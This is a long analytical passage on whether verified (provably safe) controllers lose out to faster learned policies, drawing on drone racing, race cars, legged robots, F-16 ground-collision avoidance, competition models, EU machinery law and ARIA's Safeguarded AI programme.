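A proof cannot establish that its equations describe the real machine. Even if Lean confirmed every step of the proof for the ten-variable drone, a real drone whose motors lag might still leave the intended path, as Kunapuli and colleagues' simulated drone did when training left out motor effects. A perfect prover also could not recover the speed that the stopping robot lost because of uncertainty about its brakes. AI could help reduce that uncertainty by planning tests and fitting better models, but the evidence would have to come from measurements on the machine.

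## What racing teams and manufacturers chose

Researchers choose the conditions for laboratory comparisons, while people who race, sell robots or protect pilots also have to pay for crashes, engineering time and lost customers. Their choices are therefore useful but indirect evidence about the tradeoffs of verification in practice. A team may choose a learned policy because it is faster, because someone on the team already knows how to train one, or because nobody has time to write a proof.

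When a verified controller competes with a faster learned policy for the same job, there are four possible outcomes:

- **Kept.** The developer keeps the verified controller and accepts lower performance.
- **Reduced to a filter.** The learned policy runs the machine, and the guarantee covers only a safety filter that steps in when necessary.
- **Loosened.** The developer keeps the verified controller but relaxes its specification or assumes a better-behaved machine. The factory robot described earlier, whose energy limits protect hands but not heads, comes close to this.
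- **Dropped.** The developer switches to a learned policy and gives up the proof.

All four assume that a verified controller existed. Most of the best-known cases had none, so those cases only allow a comparison between model-based control and learned control.

### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League held a race in which every team flew the same drone and could change little except its software. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and the organisers banned external tracking systems. The main event, the Grand Challenge, was a time trial of two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. According to ESA (2025), this was the first international competition in which an autonomous drone beat human champions.

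The winner was MAVLab, the Delft University of Technology group that ran the motor-control experiment described earlier. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its system. One program estimates the drone's position and speed from the camera and motion sensor. A network with three layers of 64 units then turns this estimate into motor commands 500 times a second, with no inner control loop. The drone reached 28.23 m/s, or just over 100 km/h, and its fastest two laps took 16.56 seconds.

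MAVLab trained six versions of the network and named each after its best time, so M16 finished in just over 16 seconds and M23 in just over 23. The faster versions crashed more. M23 was the most reliable, completing 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), though with so few flights its true completion rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to hardware and development problems. M17, which won the Grand Challenge, completed five of seven flights.

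M23 was trained with a smaller target area inside each gate than M16, and with larger random changes to the drone's properties. A stricter specification and a larger uncertainty set make a verified controller cautious in much the same way. M23's training made it more reliable but lost it about 40% in time, and did not produce a proof.

A proof about the flight controller would probably have prevented few of the crashes. Both of M17's crashes came from its motion sensor, which gave wildly wrong readings when accelerations exceeded its 16 g limit. In some flights, loose camera cables corrupted up to 75% of the images. A proof that assumes the controller receives the drone's true state would not have applied in either case. MAVLab fixed the sensor problem by substituting predictions from a model of the drone whenever the readings became implausible, and M17 completed all three of its flights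 with this correction.

### A slower drone with a planner

The Korean university KAIST came third in the Grand Challenge with a more conventional design, which Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*. A planner computed the whole trajectory before the race, model predictive control (MPC) followed it, and a standard inner loop controlled the motors.

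| | MAVLab | KAIST |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One network that commands the motors | Planned trajectory, MPC and inner loop |
| Control updates per second | 500 | 200 (MPC) |
| Camera images per second | 90 | 30 |
| Grand Challenge time | About 17 s | 36.8 s |
| Top speed on the main course | 28.2 m/s | 12.0 m/s (43.2 km/h) |
| Four-drone race | Third, after a crash | Second |

MAVLab's Grand Challenge time comes from *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*, an account by TII, the Abu Dhabi research institute whose team won the four-drone race.

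The twofold gap between learned and model-based control in this table partly reflects how hard each team flew its drone. Halving the time on a fixed path takes four times the acceleration, so KAIST's drone was using only about a fifth of the acceleration that MAVLab's used. Azhari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not push the drone to its physical limits. In the laboratory race described earlier, where a tracking system measured the drone's position, the learned policy was only 3% faster than the best MPC on completed laps.

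KAIST's drone was slow largely because it had few landmarks for estimating its position. Plain curtains surrounded the hall, leaving almost nothing but the gates. Even after the drone used gate sightings to correct its estimate, the average error across the team's test recordings was 0.56 metres. A drone 0.3 metres wide has about 0.6 metres of clearance on each side of a 1.5-metre opening. The error is probably smaller near a gate, where the camera has a good view, but it still leaves little room for a controller that also strays from its path.

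The planner gave up some speed to keep the gates in view. It turned the drone towards the next gate early and took a wider route through the hardest manoeuvre, a dive that reverses direction between two stacked gates. The same MPC reached 16.4 m/s on a straight course with few gates and stayed within 0.2 metres of its path on average, so it was not the reason the drone was limited to 12 m/s on the main course. When the team raised the speed target on the main course to 14 m/s, the drone completed the first lap a second faster and then crashed at the twelfth gate.

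KAIST also had little time to practice. Teams got 30 to 60 minutes a day, and Azhari and colleagues considered learned control hard to deploy under those conditions. MAVLab deployed it by training networks during the competition. Neither team used a verified controller, so choosing between their approaches did not mean giving up a proof.

### What the rules rewarded

The Grand Challenge counted only each team's best time, so a crash did little harm beyond repairs and lost minutes. If M17's true success rate was five in seven and its flights were independent, three attempts gave it a 98% chance of finishing at least once. M23's extra reliability therefore gave it almost no advantage in this format.

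In a knockout tournament, a single crash can eliminate a team. The chance of three clean flights in a row was about 36% for M17 and 69% for M23. But M23 would have been no faster than the better human pilots, who recorded times between 19.1 and 24.1 seconds. MAVLab therefore flew its fastest networks against the humans and won all three rounds. Its human opponents recorded no finishing times in those rounds, and the drone did not record one in the final.

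MAVLab's drone could not detect other drones, which mattered more in the four-drone race. It took off first, caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them. KAIST's drone had no collision avoidance either, but it finished the course.

### The 2026 competitions

At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, the AI teams again traded speed against reliability. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that TII Racing, the institute's own team, set the fastest lap in a speed trial on a clear track, at 12.032 seconds, and MAVLab came second at 12.832. MAVLab won the four-drone race, in which only one drone finished.

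Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, published by TII, reports that human pilot Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's autonomous drone by five heats to four in the final. In the early heats, Kim often let the drone lead and flew clean lines while he waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, said Kim's advantage was that he could recover from a mistake. Her team trains its models with disturbances, but changes in lighting and turbulence from another drone can still disrupt them.

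A proof can cover recovery, as with the certified regions described earlier. A drone that could recover after clipping a gate might have won the final without flying any faster. But the proof would also have to cover cases where the drone's camera has just lost sight of the course, and no published method comes close to doing this at racing speed.

The defence company Anduril ran a larger competition in 2026, the AI Grand Prix, again with identical drones. According to the organisers' AI Grand Prix page, the ranking depends mainly on time, but a run counts only if the drone passes the gates. The organisers also warn teams there that flying faster may mean missing more gates. Unlike in Abu Dhabi, the drones did not have the gates' exact positions.

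About 3,000 teams entered the virtual qualifying rounds. Fifteen reached the September semifinal in California, and ten of those qualified for a final in Ohio. In *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, Brejlová describes how a Czech company, Remānguys, qualified by flying slowly. Its drone found one gate, steered carefully through it and only then looked for the next. The team came ninth. A Kazakh team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate.

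Caution seems to help more on an unfamiliar course. A fast policy can exploit a track it has practised thousands of times in simulation, but a drone that doesn't know where the next gate is has to keep enough distance to react, like the stopping robot. Remānguys' place also reflects how many rivals failed to fly well, so it is better evidence of the ability to complete the course than of the best possible speed.

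### A race car that kept its planner

In April 2024, eight teams in Abu Dhabi's league for full-size autonomous cars raced identical 550-horsepower cars on the Formula 1 circuit. The Technical University of Munich won with a planner and a tracking controller, as Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) explain in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*. The software used learning for some tasks, including detecting other cars.

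The planner described by Hoffmann and colleagues computes an emergency trajectory alongside the one the car is meant to follow, and a separate component can override the controller's commands in a severe emergency. This is much like a safety filter, although they do not list a proof among their contributions. The planner also rejects or penalises any trajectory that would need more grip than the tyres have.

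The team reduced its uncertainty by measuring the track. Grip commonly varies by 50% around a circuit, and a planner that used one value everywhere would have to assume the lowest or risk sliding off. The team therefore divided the track into cells and stored a grip value for each. Ignoring aerodynamic downforce, the highest speed in a corner grows with the square root of grip, so a corner with 50% more grip allows 22% more speed. The planner assumed lower grip away from the usual racing line, where the team had less data.

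A crash costs far more with a full-size race car than with a one-kilogram drone, which may be part of why the Munich team kept a planner whose decisions engineers can inspect. But car and drone teams also inherit different software and expertise, and comparing one winner from each league isn't enough to tell how much each factor mattered.

### Walking robots for sale

Companies that make legged robots moved from model-based to learned control more gradually, and Boston Dynamics, whose history is the best documented, kept both. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the company's legged robots historically used MPC, which works well when the model behaves much like the real robot. Release 4.0 of the software for Spot, its four-legged robot, added reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* describes the result as a hybrid of learning and MPC,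 and the company's stated reason for the change was to make the robot more stable in the hardest environments, not faster.

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes policies that run the Spot robot at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of the manufacturer's default controller. The researchers recorded Spot's movements on real hardware, adjusted uncertain parameters in their simulator until the simulated movements matched, and then trained the policies in that simulator. More than three times the speed means more than nine times the kinetic energy in a collision, so a company that sells robots to factories has good reason not to offer this speed even if the policy never falls. Comparing the two top speeds would overstate how much model-based control limits speed, because part of the difference is probably a product decision.

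Boston Dynamics also has operating data that no laboratory has. At the time of its article, its Spot robots had walked over 250,000 kilometres and were adding almost 40,000 every three months. A fleet this large lets the company measure failure rates directly, so a proof is less valuable to it. If a new controller walked 40,000 kilometres without a serious accident, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that such accidents happen less than once per 13,000 kilometres. But the old controller's record doesn't apply to a new one, so much of the evidence for a new controller comes from its first customers.

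ANYbotics, the Swiss maker of the walking robot ANYmal, went further towards learning. Its *Superior Robot Mobility* explains that ANYmal uses a policy trained beforehand in simulation, rather than optimising its movement while it walks, and gives the example of climbing grated stairs with gaps between the steps. A later webinar, *Product Update*, describes combining learned walking with sensing of the robot's immediate surroundings.

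Academic users of the same robot had already switched to learned control. One team in the 2020 urban round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military-funded contest in underground exploration, replaced the model-based controller on its two ANYmals with a learned one. The learned controller had no failures in four one-hour missions, though at 95% confidence that record doesn't rule out a failure rate as high as one every 80 minutes.

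Unitree, a Chinese maker of cheaper robots, publishes code for training walking policies in simulation and transferring them to its four-legged Go2 and its humanoids. Its earlier teaching code for four-legged robots used model-based control. Unitree publishes this code for its customers, and its robots may ship with different controllers.

None of these companies is publicly known to have sold a robot whose walking controller came with a proof. Their older controllers were model-based and, like most MPC in practice, relied on testing, so moving to learning did not mean giving up verification. The move shows that learned walking had become good enough to sell, though Boston Dynamics saw enough value in MPC to keep it.

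### A filter that fighter pilots accept

The US Air Force has used an automatic safety filter on F-16 fighter jets since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to keep pilots from flying into the ground when they lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented. Such crashes accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

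The system works in a loop:

1. It predicts the path that the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began now. The recovery rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
2. It compares this path, with a margin for error, with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If the path clears the ground, it does nothing. If waiting any longer would make the recovery unsafe, it takes over, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

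Thumm and Althoff's shield for robot arms follows the same principle as Auto GCAS. But public accounts of Auto GCAS describe simulation and flight tests, so its assurance seems to rest on testing rather than a proof that covers every state.

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Pilots switch off a filter that keeps interrupting low-level flying, even if it prevents collisions. The designers therefore studied how late test pilots would choose to pull up and made the system act later than that.

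A jet diving at 45 degrees at a constant 250 m/s needs about 450 metres of height for a 5 g recovery. Starting the recovery two seconds earlier would raise the trigger height by about 350 metres, into airspace where a pilot on a practice bombing run may be flying deliberately. Waiting until the last moment restricts useful flying very little, as long as the prediction and the map are accurate.

Even rare false alarms would matter because real emergencies are so uncommon. In 2019, when Lockheed Martin announced the system for the newer F-35, it credited the F-16 version with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots in about five years, or one or two aircraft a year. The count has grown since. A fleet of 600 jets that each fly 200 hours a year would fly 120,000 hours in total, so one unwanted activation per 1,000 hours would interrupt pilots 120 times a year, around a hundred times for each aircraft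 saved.

Figures for unwanted activations are much harder to find than figures for saves, so the ratio between them is unclear. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in the system's first year of service and reported in 2017 that pilots generally trusted it, which suggests it did not interrupt them often.

Auto GCAS is the strongest case here of a safety filter that developers put into service and users kept. An F-16 pilot almost never wants to be in a state from which the jet can barely avoid the ground, but the fastest line through a drone racing gate passes within centimetres of its frame. A filter with equally good predictions would therefore intervene far more often in a drone race.

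### A learned driver with a rule-based backup

At the CES technology show in January 2026, Nvidia described driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car. The software runs a large neural network trained to drive from camera images alongside a conventional system, in which engineers wrote separate parts for detecting objects, planning and control. A third component checks whether the network can handle the current situation safely and, if not, switches to the conventional system. The human driver remains responsible throughout.

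The learned system does most of the driving and the conventional system serves as a backup, which resembles the "reduced to a filter" outcome. But the conventional system is not verified in the strict sense, and the arrangement depends on the component that chooses between the two. If that component is overconfident in fog, the backup will not take over. The announcement did not include how often the conventional system takes over, which would be the best measure of how much performance the driver loses to it.

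A simple rule shows how such a backup could become a nuisance. Many rule-based systems limit how closely a car may follow another. If the car ahead, at speed w, suddenly brakes at b, a car behind it at speed v that reacts after t seconds and brakes at a needs a gap of at least

vt + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

At 30 m/s with a reaction time of half a second, the gap is 15 metres if both cars brake at 8 m/s². If the designer assumes only 6 m/s² for the car behind, the gap grows to 34 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep pulling into a gap that large, and the backup would brake each time to restore it. The developer could make the ride smoother by assuming better brakes, without changing the rule or the software that checks it, and customers would not notice the less cautious assumption.

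## Does the gap create pressure to drop verification?

The worry about competition runs as follows:

1. Verified controllers are slower than learned policies.
2. Customers pay for speed.
3. Failures are rare, or they hurt people other than the firm and its customers.
4. A firm that keeps verification therefore loses sales to firms that drop it, until only unverified controllers remain on the market.

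Each step in the argument that the performance gap creates pressure to drop verification holds in some markets and fails in others. Drone racing supports the claim that verified controllers are slower, but only indirectly, because the 14% gap in lap time was between two unverified controllers. The claim is false for robot arms that work beside people, where the arm with proved energy limits got far more done than arms that followed simpler, unproved speed rules.

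Customers pay for speed only where movement limits their output. Suppose a warehouse robot drives for 30 seconds on each trip and waits 60 seconds while someone loads it. A controller that lengthens the drive by 14% adds about four seconds and reduces trips per hour by 4.5%.

The strongest part of the argument is that failures are too rare for customers to notice the risk, whereas a one-hour demonstration shows which drone is faster. Ruling out a crash rate of 3 in 100,000 flights with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 flights without a crash. A customer with ten drones that each fly 20 times a day would need 500 days to complete that many flights.

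The conclusion also assumes that firms have a verified controller to give up, that they must keep or drop all of it, and that their rivals can legally sell products without one. As far as is publicly known, none of the racing teams and robot makers described earlier had a verified controller.

### When a proof pays for itself

Verification is worth paying for when

value lost per use < reduction in failure probability × cost of a failure

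In an invented example, a delivery drone earns 5 euros per flight, and a verified controller makes each trip a seventh longer. If another parcel is always waiting, the drone completes 12.5% fewer trips, which is equivalent to losing 0.625 euros per flight. A crash costs 20,000 euros, or 32,000 times as much, so the verified controller is worth using if it prevents at least one crash in every 32,000 flights.

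Even a perfect proof can prevent only the crashes the learned policy would have had, so if that policy's crash rate is below the threshold, the firm should fly it unverified. The table shows how the threshold rises under less favourable assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Crash rate of the learned policy at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|
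| The proof prevents every crash and the firm bears the full cost | 3 in 100,000 |
| The firm bears only 5,000 euros per crash, and other people bear the rest | 12.5 in 100,000 |
| The proof prevents only half of the crashes | 25 in 100,000 |
| The proof costs 500,000 euros, spread over a million flights | 45 in 100,000 |

In the second row, the firm's interest differs from everyone else's. If the learned policy crashes 8 times in 100,000 flights and the proof would prevent every crash, verification saves 1.60 euros per flight and costs 0.625. The firm's share of the saving is only 0.40 euros, so it drops the proof.

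### Racing and aviation

The pressure to drop verification is strongest in racing, because a small loss of speed can lose a team the whole prize, while a crash usually damages only the drone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flying more slowly lowers a team's expected prize money by 1,000 euros per attempt and a crash costs 500 euros. To make up for the lost prize money, the proof would have to lower the probability of a crash by 200 percentage points, which is impossible. The pressure is weaker in formats with penalties for crashes, as in Abu Dhabi, where the human pilot waited for the faster drone to make a mistake.

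In aviation, the same calculation favours safety. If a verified controller lowered the value of a 20,000-euro airliner flight by 1%, or 200 euros, and a crash cost a billion euros, the proof would pay for itself if it prevented one crash in every five million flights. Airlines also cannot undercut each other by flying uncertified aircraft, so none gains by leaving out the safety evidence.

That evidence need not be a proof. Certification of aircraft software relies heavily on testing and controlled development, and since 2011 a supplement to the main standard has let manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis. Much of the remaining evidence comes from redundancy. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, two independent components that each fail with probability 1/n fail together with probability 1/n². Two independent channels that each fail once in 32,000 hours would therefore fail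 together about once in a billion hours. This rule would not apply to two copies of the same neural network, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

### Models of a race

The best-known formal model of this kind of pressure concerns teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but its structure is general. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, assume that:

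- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity.

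Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The loss is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Precautions therefore fall as rivals multiply or as enmity grows, and rise when capability matters more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

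| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about rivals' capability raises the risk, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to skip precautions. If capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, adding rivals makes the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

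The model suggests that identical drones lead to reckless racing, because μ is then small and much of the remaining advantage comes from flying closer to the limit.

In the same model, a binding rule can make every team better off. With five teams, full enmity, μ = 2 and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.08. The teams cut corners only because they cannot trust each other not to. If a regulator forced everyone to choose 1, each team would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.2.

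The model has no regulator, as a reader pointed out to Armstrong in the online discussion *AI arms race*. The discussion also includes the point that a system may need some safety to work at all. Robot markets also differ from the model in that many firms can sell at once, and a firm whose robots keep falling over loses repeat customers, which should make it more careful. But a real firm may pay for only part of the damage from a disaster, which should make it less careful than the model's winner, which loses its whole prize.

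In 2022, Robert Trager and four co-authors described a later model of what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it. Each firm chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a firm could keep its performance and become safer, or accept the old level of risk and use the breakthrough to outperform its rivals. Economists call the second response risk compensation, and competition can make it cancel the whole safety gain.

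The drone that flew through obstacles with a depth camera shows how this could happen. At 5 m/s, its safety filter cut failed runs from 6% to zero. If a developer used the filter as a reason to fly at 7 m/s, the drone would fail in 25% of runs, about four times as often as it did at 5 m/s with no filter.

Risk compensation stops when firms reach a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Once firms are at that boundary, cheaper safety always reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation points out that small safety improvements therefore help most among firms that care least about safety, because those firms are already there. On this view, a better filter would mainly prevent crashes in a race, where drones already use nearly all their thrust, but would mainly raise speeds in a warehouse. Cheaper safety can raise total risk in the model, but only under assumptions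 that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely in practice.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager also worked on, models firms that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising the more safety-conscious firms does not reliably make the outcome safer if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

A proof limits risk compensation in a way that better filters and training methods do not. If perfect tools raised the stopping robot's verified speed from 6.00 to 6.59 m/s, the robot would still provably stop within 5 metres under the same assumptions, but it would carry 21% more energy into a collision if an assumption failed. To take on any further risk, the developer would have to change the specification or the assumptions about the machine, and a regulator or customer who can read them may notice the change.

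### What European law asks for

Certification can remove the pressure to drop verification by keeping uncertified rivals off the market. For robots in the European Union, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date it applies from 14 January to 20 January 2027. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, the regulation sets mandatory health and safety requirements and leaves most technical details to harmonised standards.

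The regulation does not require a mathematical proof, and most manufacturers may assess their own machines. Only six categories need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)*. Two of the six involve machine learning: safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour, and machines that contain them. A learned safety filter may therefore need an outside assessment that a conventional, provable filter around a learned policy would not.

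Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, points in the same direction. Under it, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems that only optimise performance do not count. This definition belongs to the EU's AI Act, and regulators may not read the Machinery Regulation the same way. If they do, manufacturers have a good reason to use an unverified network for performance and a small, provable filter for safety. This division suits walking robots badly, because the same policy moves the robot forward and keeps it from falling on someone.

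It is also unclear which networks are "self-evolving". The regulation's risk-assessment rule, as quoted by the product-conformity consultancy IBF Solutions, covers foreseeable hazards from a machine's evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025), another consultancy, argues that behaviour learned in training counts even if learning has stopped, but this is one firm's reading. If regulators reject it, most of the policies described so far would not need the outside assessment, because their developers freeze them before use.

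The technical rules will come after the law. A further act setting AI requirements for machines is due by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). In September, the trade magazine Le Fil Robotique's guide *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that ISO had published none of five planned safety texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots.

Until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers have to assess risks against current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. This could gradually make verification expected, because once an affordable tool can prove that an arm stops in time, a manufacturer that did not use one may struggle to argue that it followed the state of the art.

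Liability also changes what a failure costs the firm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. If the directive made the delivery company in the invented example pay the full 20,000 euros, the company's break-even rate would fall from 12.5 back to 3 in 100,000.

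Insurance could have the same effect before an accident happens. An insurer that expected 10 crashes in 100,000 flights would charge at least 2 euros per flight for the learned policy. If a proof cut the rate to 2.5, the premium could fall to 0.50 euros, saving more than the 0.625 euros that verification costs. But the insurer, like the customer, would have difficulty telling those two crash rates apart. If it charges the same premium for both drones, operators have a reason to choose the faster one.

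### Guarantees as a way into closed markets

Supporters of verification expect it to create business as well as restrict it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that many businesses cannot use current AI because their clients demand more robustness than it offers. In such a market, a verified controller competes with a person or an older machine, so a 12.5% loss against an unverified policy does not matter.

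Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a high "safety tax" gives developers a reason to skip safety measures. They argue that guarantees would become cheaper over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools but must repeat tests for each new system. In the last row of the break-even table, spreading the cost of the proof over ten million flights instead of one million would lower the threshold from 45 to 27 in 100,000.

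The saving is probably smaller for robots than for software. A specification such as "stop before touching anyone" carries over from one arm to the next, but engineers have to measure each new machine's brakes and delays. Spreading the cost of the proof also doesn't make the robot faster, so a drone that flies 12.5% fewer trips loses that income however many copies the firm sells.

There is little sign yet of customers paying for verified controllers in robotics, so it is unclear whether a market for them exists. The robot arm is the most promising case, because the safety standard already restricts every competitor, and a more precise guarantee lets an arm do more work while still meeting the standard.

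Guarantees might also help rivals who distrust each other. Ben Goldhaber, the other guest on the podcast, argued that if everyone can inspect the specification and the proof, firms or states can check each other's systems instead of racing. The race model gives this some support, since its teams would all prefer a rule they could enforce.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest public attempt to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple designed it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

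The programme has since moved away from controlling machines:

- In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had stopped the strand that would have paid a dedicated team to develop AI for the workflow. Frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the skills anyway. The £18 million went towards verification tools.
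- ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end.
- In May 2026 Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, published the revised thesis. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

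ARIA did not list poor performance by verified controllers among its reasons. The programme had hoped that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, so that using it through a gatekeeper could become normal. Developers released more capable models sooner than the programme expected. In terms of the race model, the programme lost its best route to a rule that every team would follow.

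Ammann still lists control of physical systems as a later goal. In the thesis, she describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate that covers the behaviour of all three together. Such a certificate could let a learned policy run the machine most of the time.

### Doubts about the models

Sceptics think that the models behind such proofs are too weak to make the proofs worthwhile, since nobody has an accurate model of a cluttered kitchen or a crowd. They also expect that any specification cautious enough to be safe in such places would leave the robot doing almost nothing. Some supporters think this is the most likely way for the approach to fail. Goldhaber agreed on the podcast that even one domain would take a massive effort, but he expects better AI and growing public concern to make it feasible.

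Supporters of verification answer that a model can be useful without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the machine while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when the world stops matching the model. This works for a robot arm, which can brake to a halt, but is harder for a drone mid-dive. The monitor also has to detect situations that nobody modelled.

Cybersecurity is an easier case for verification because engineers wrote the rules by which a processor executes a program, so a model of software can be almost exact. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That guarantee protected the helicopter's software from intruders, but proving that a helicopter flies safely in gusty wind would require a model of the air, which would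 be less exact.

Much of the disagreement is about one number in the break-even rule, the share of failures that the proof would prevent. For MAVLab's winning drone, whose crashes came from its motion sensor, that share was probably zero. A proved filter against flying into the ground could have prevented a much larger share of F-16 losses, though not those caused by engine failures. A firm can estimate this share from its own accident records before it pays for a proof.
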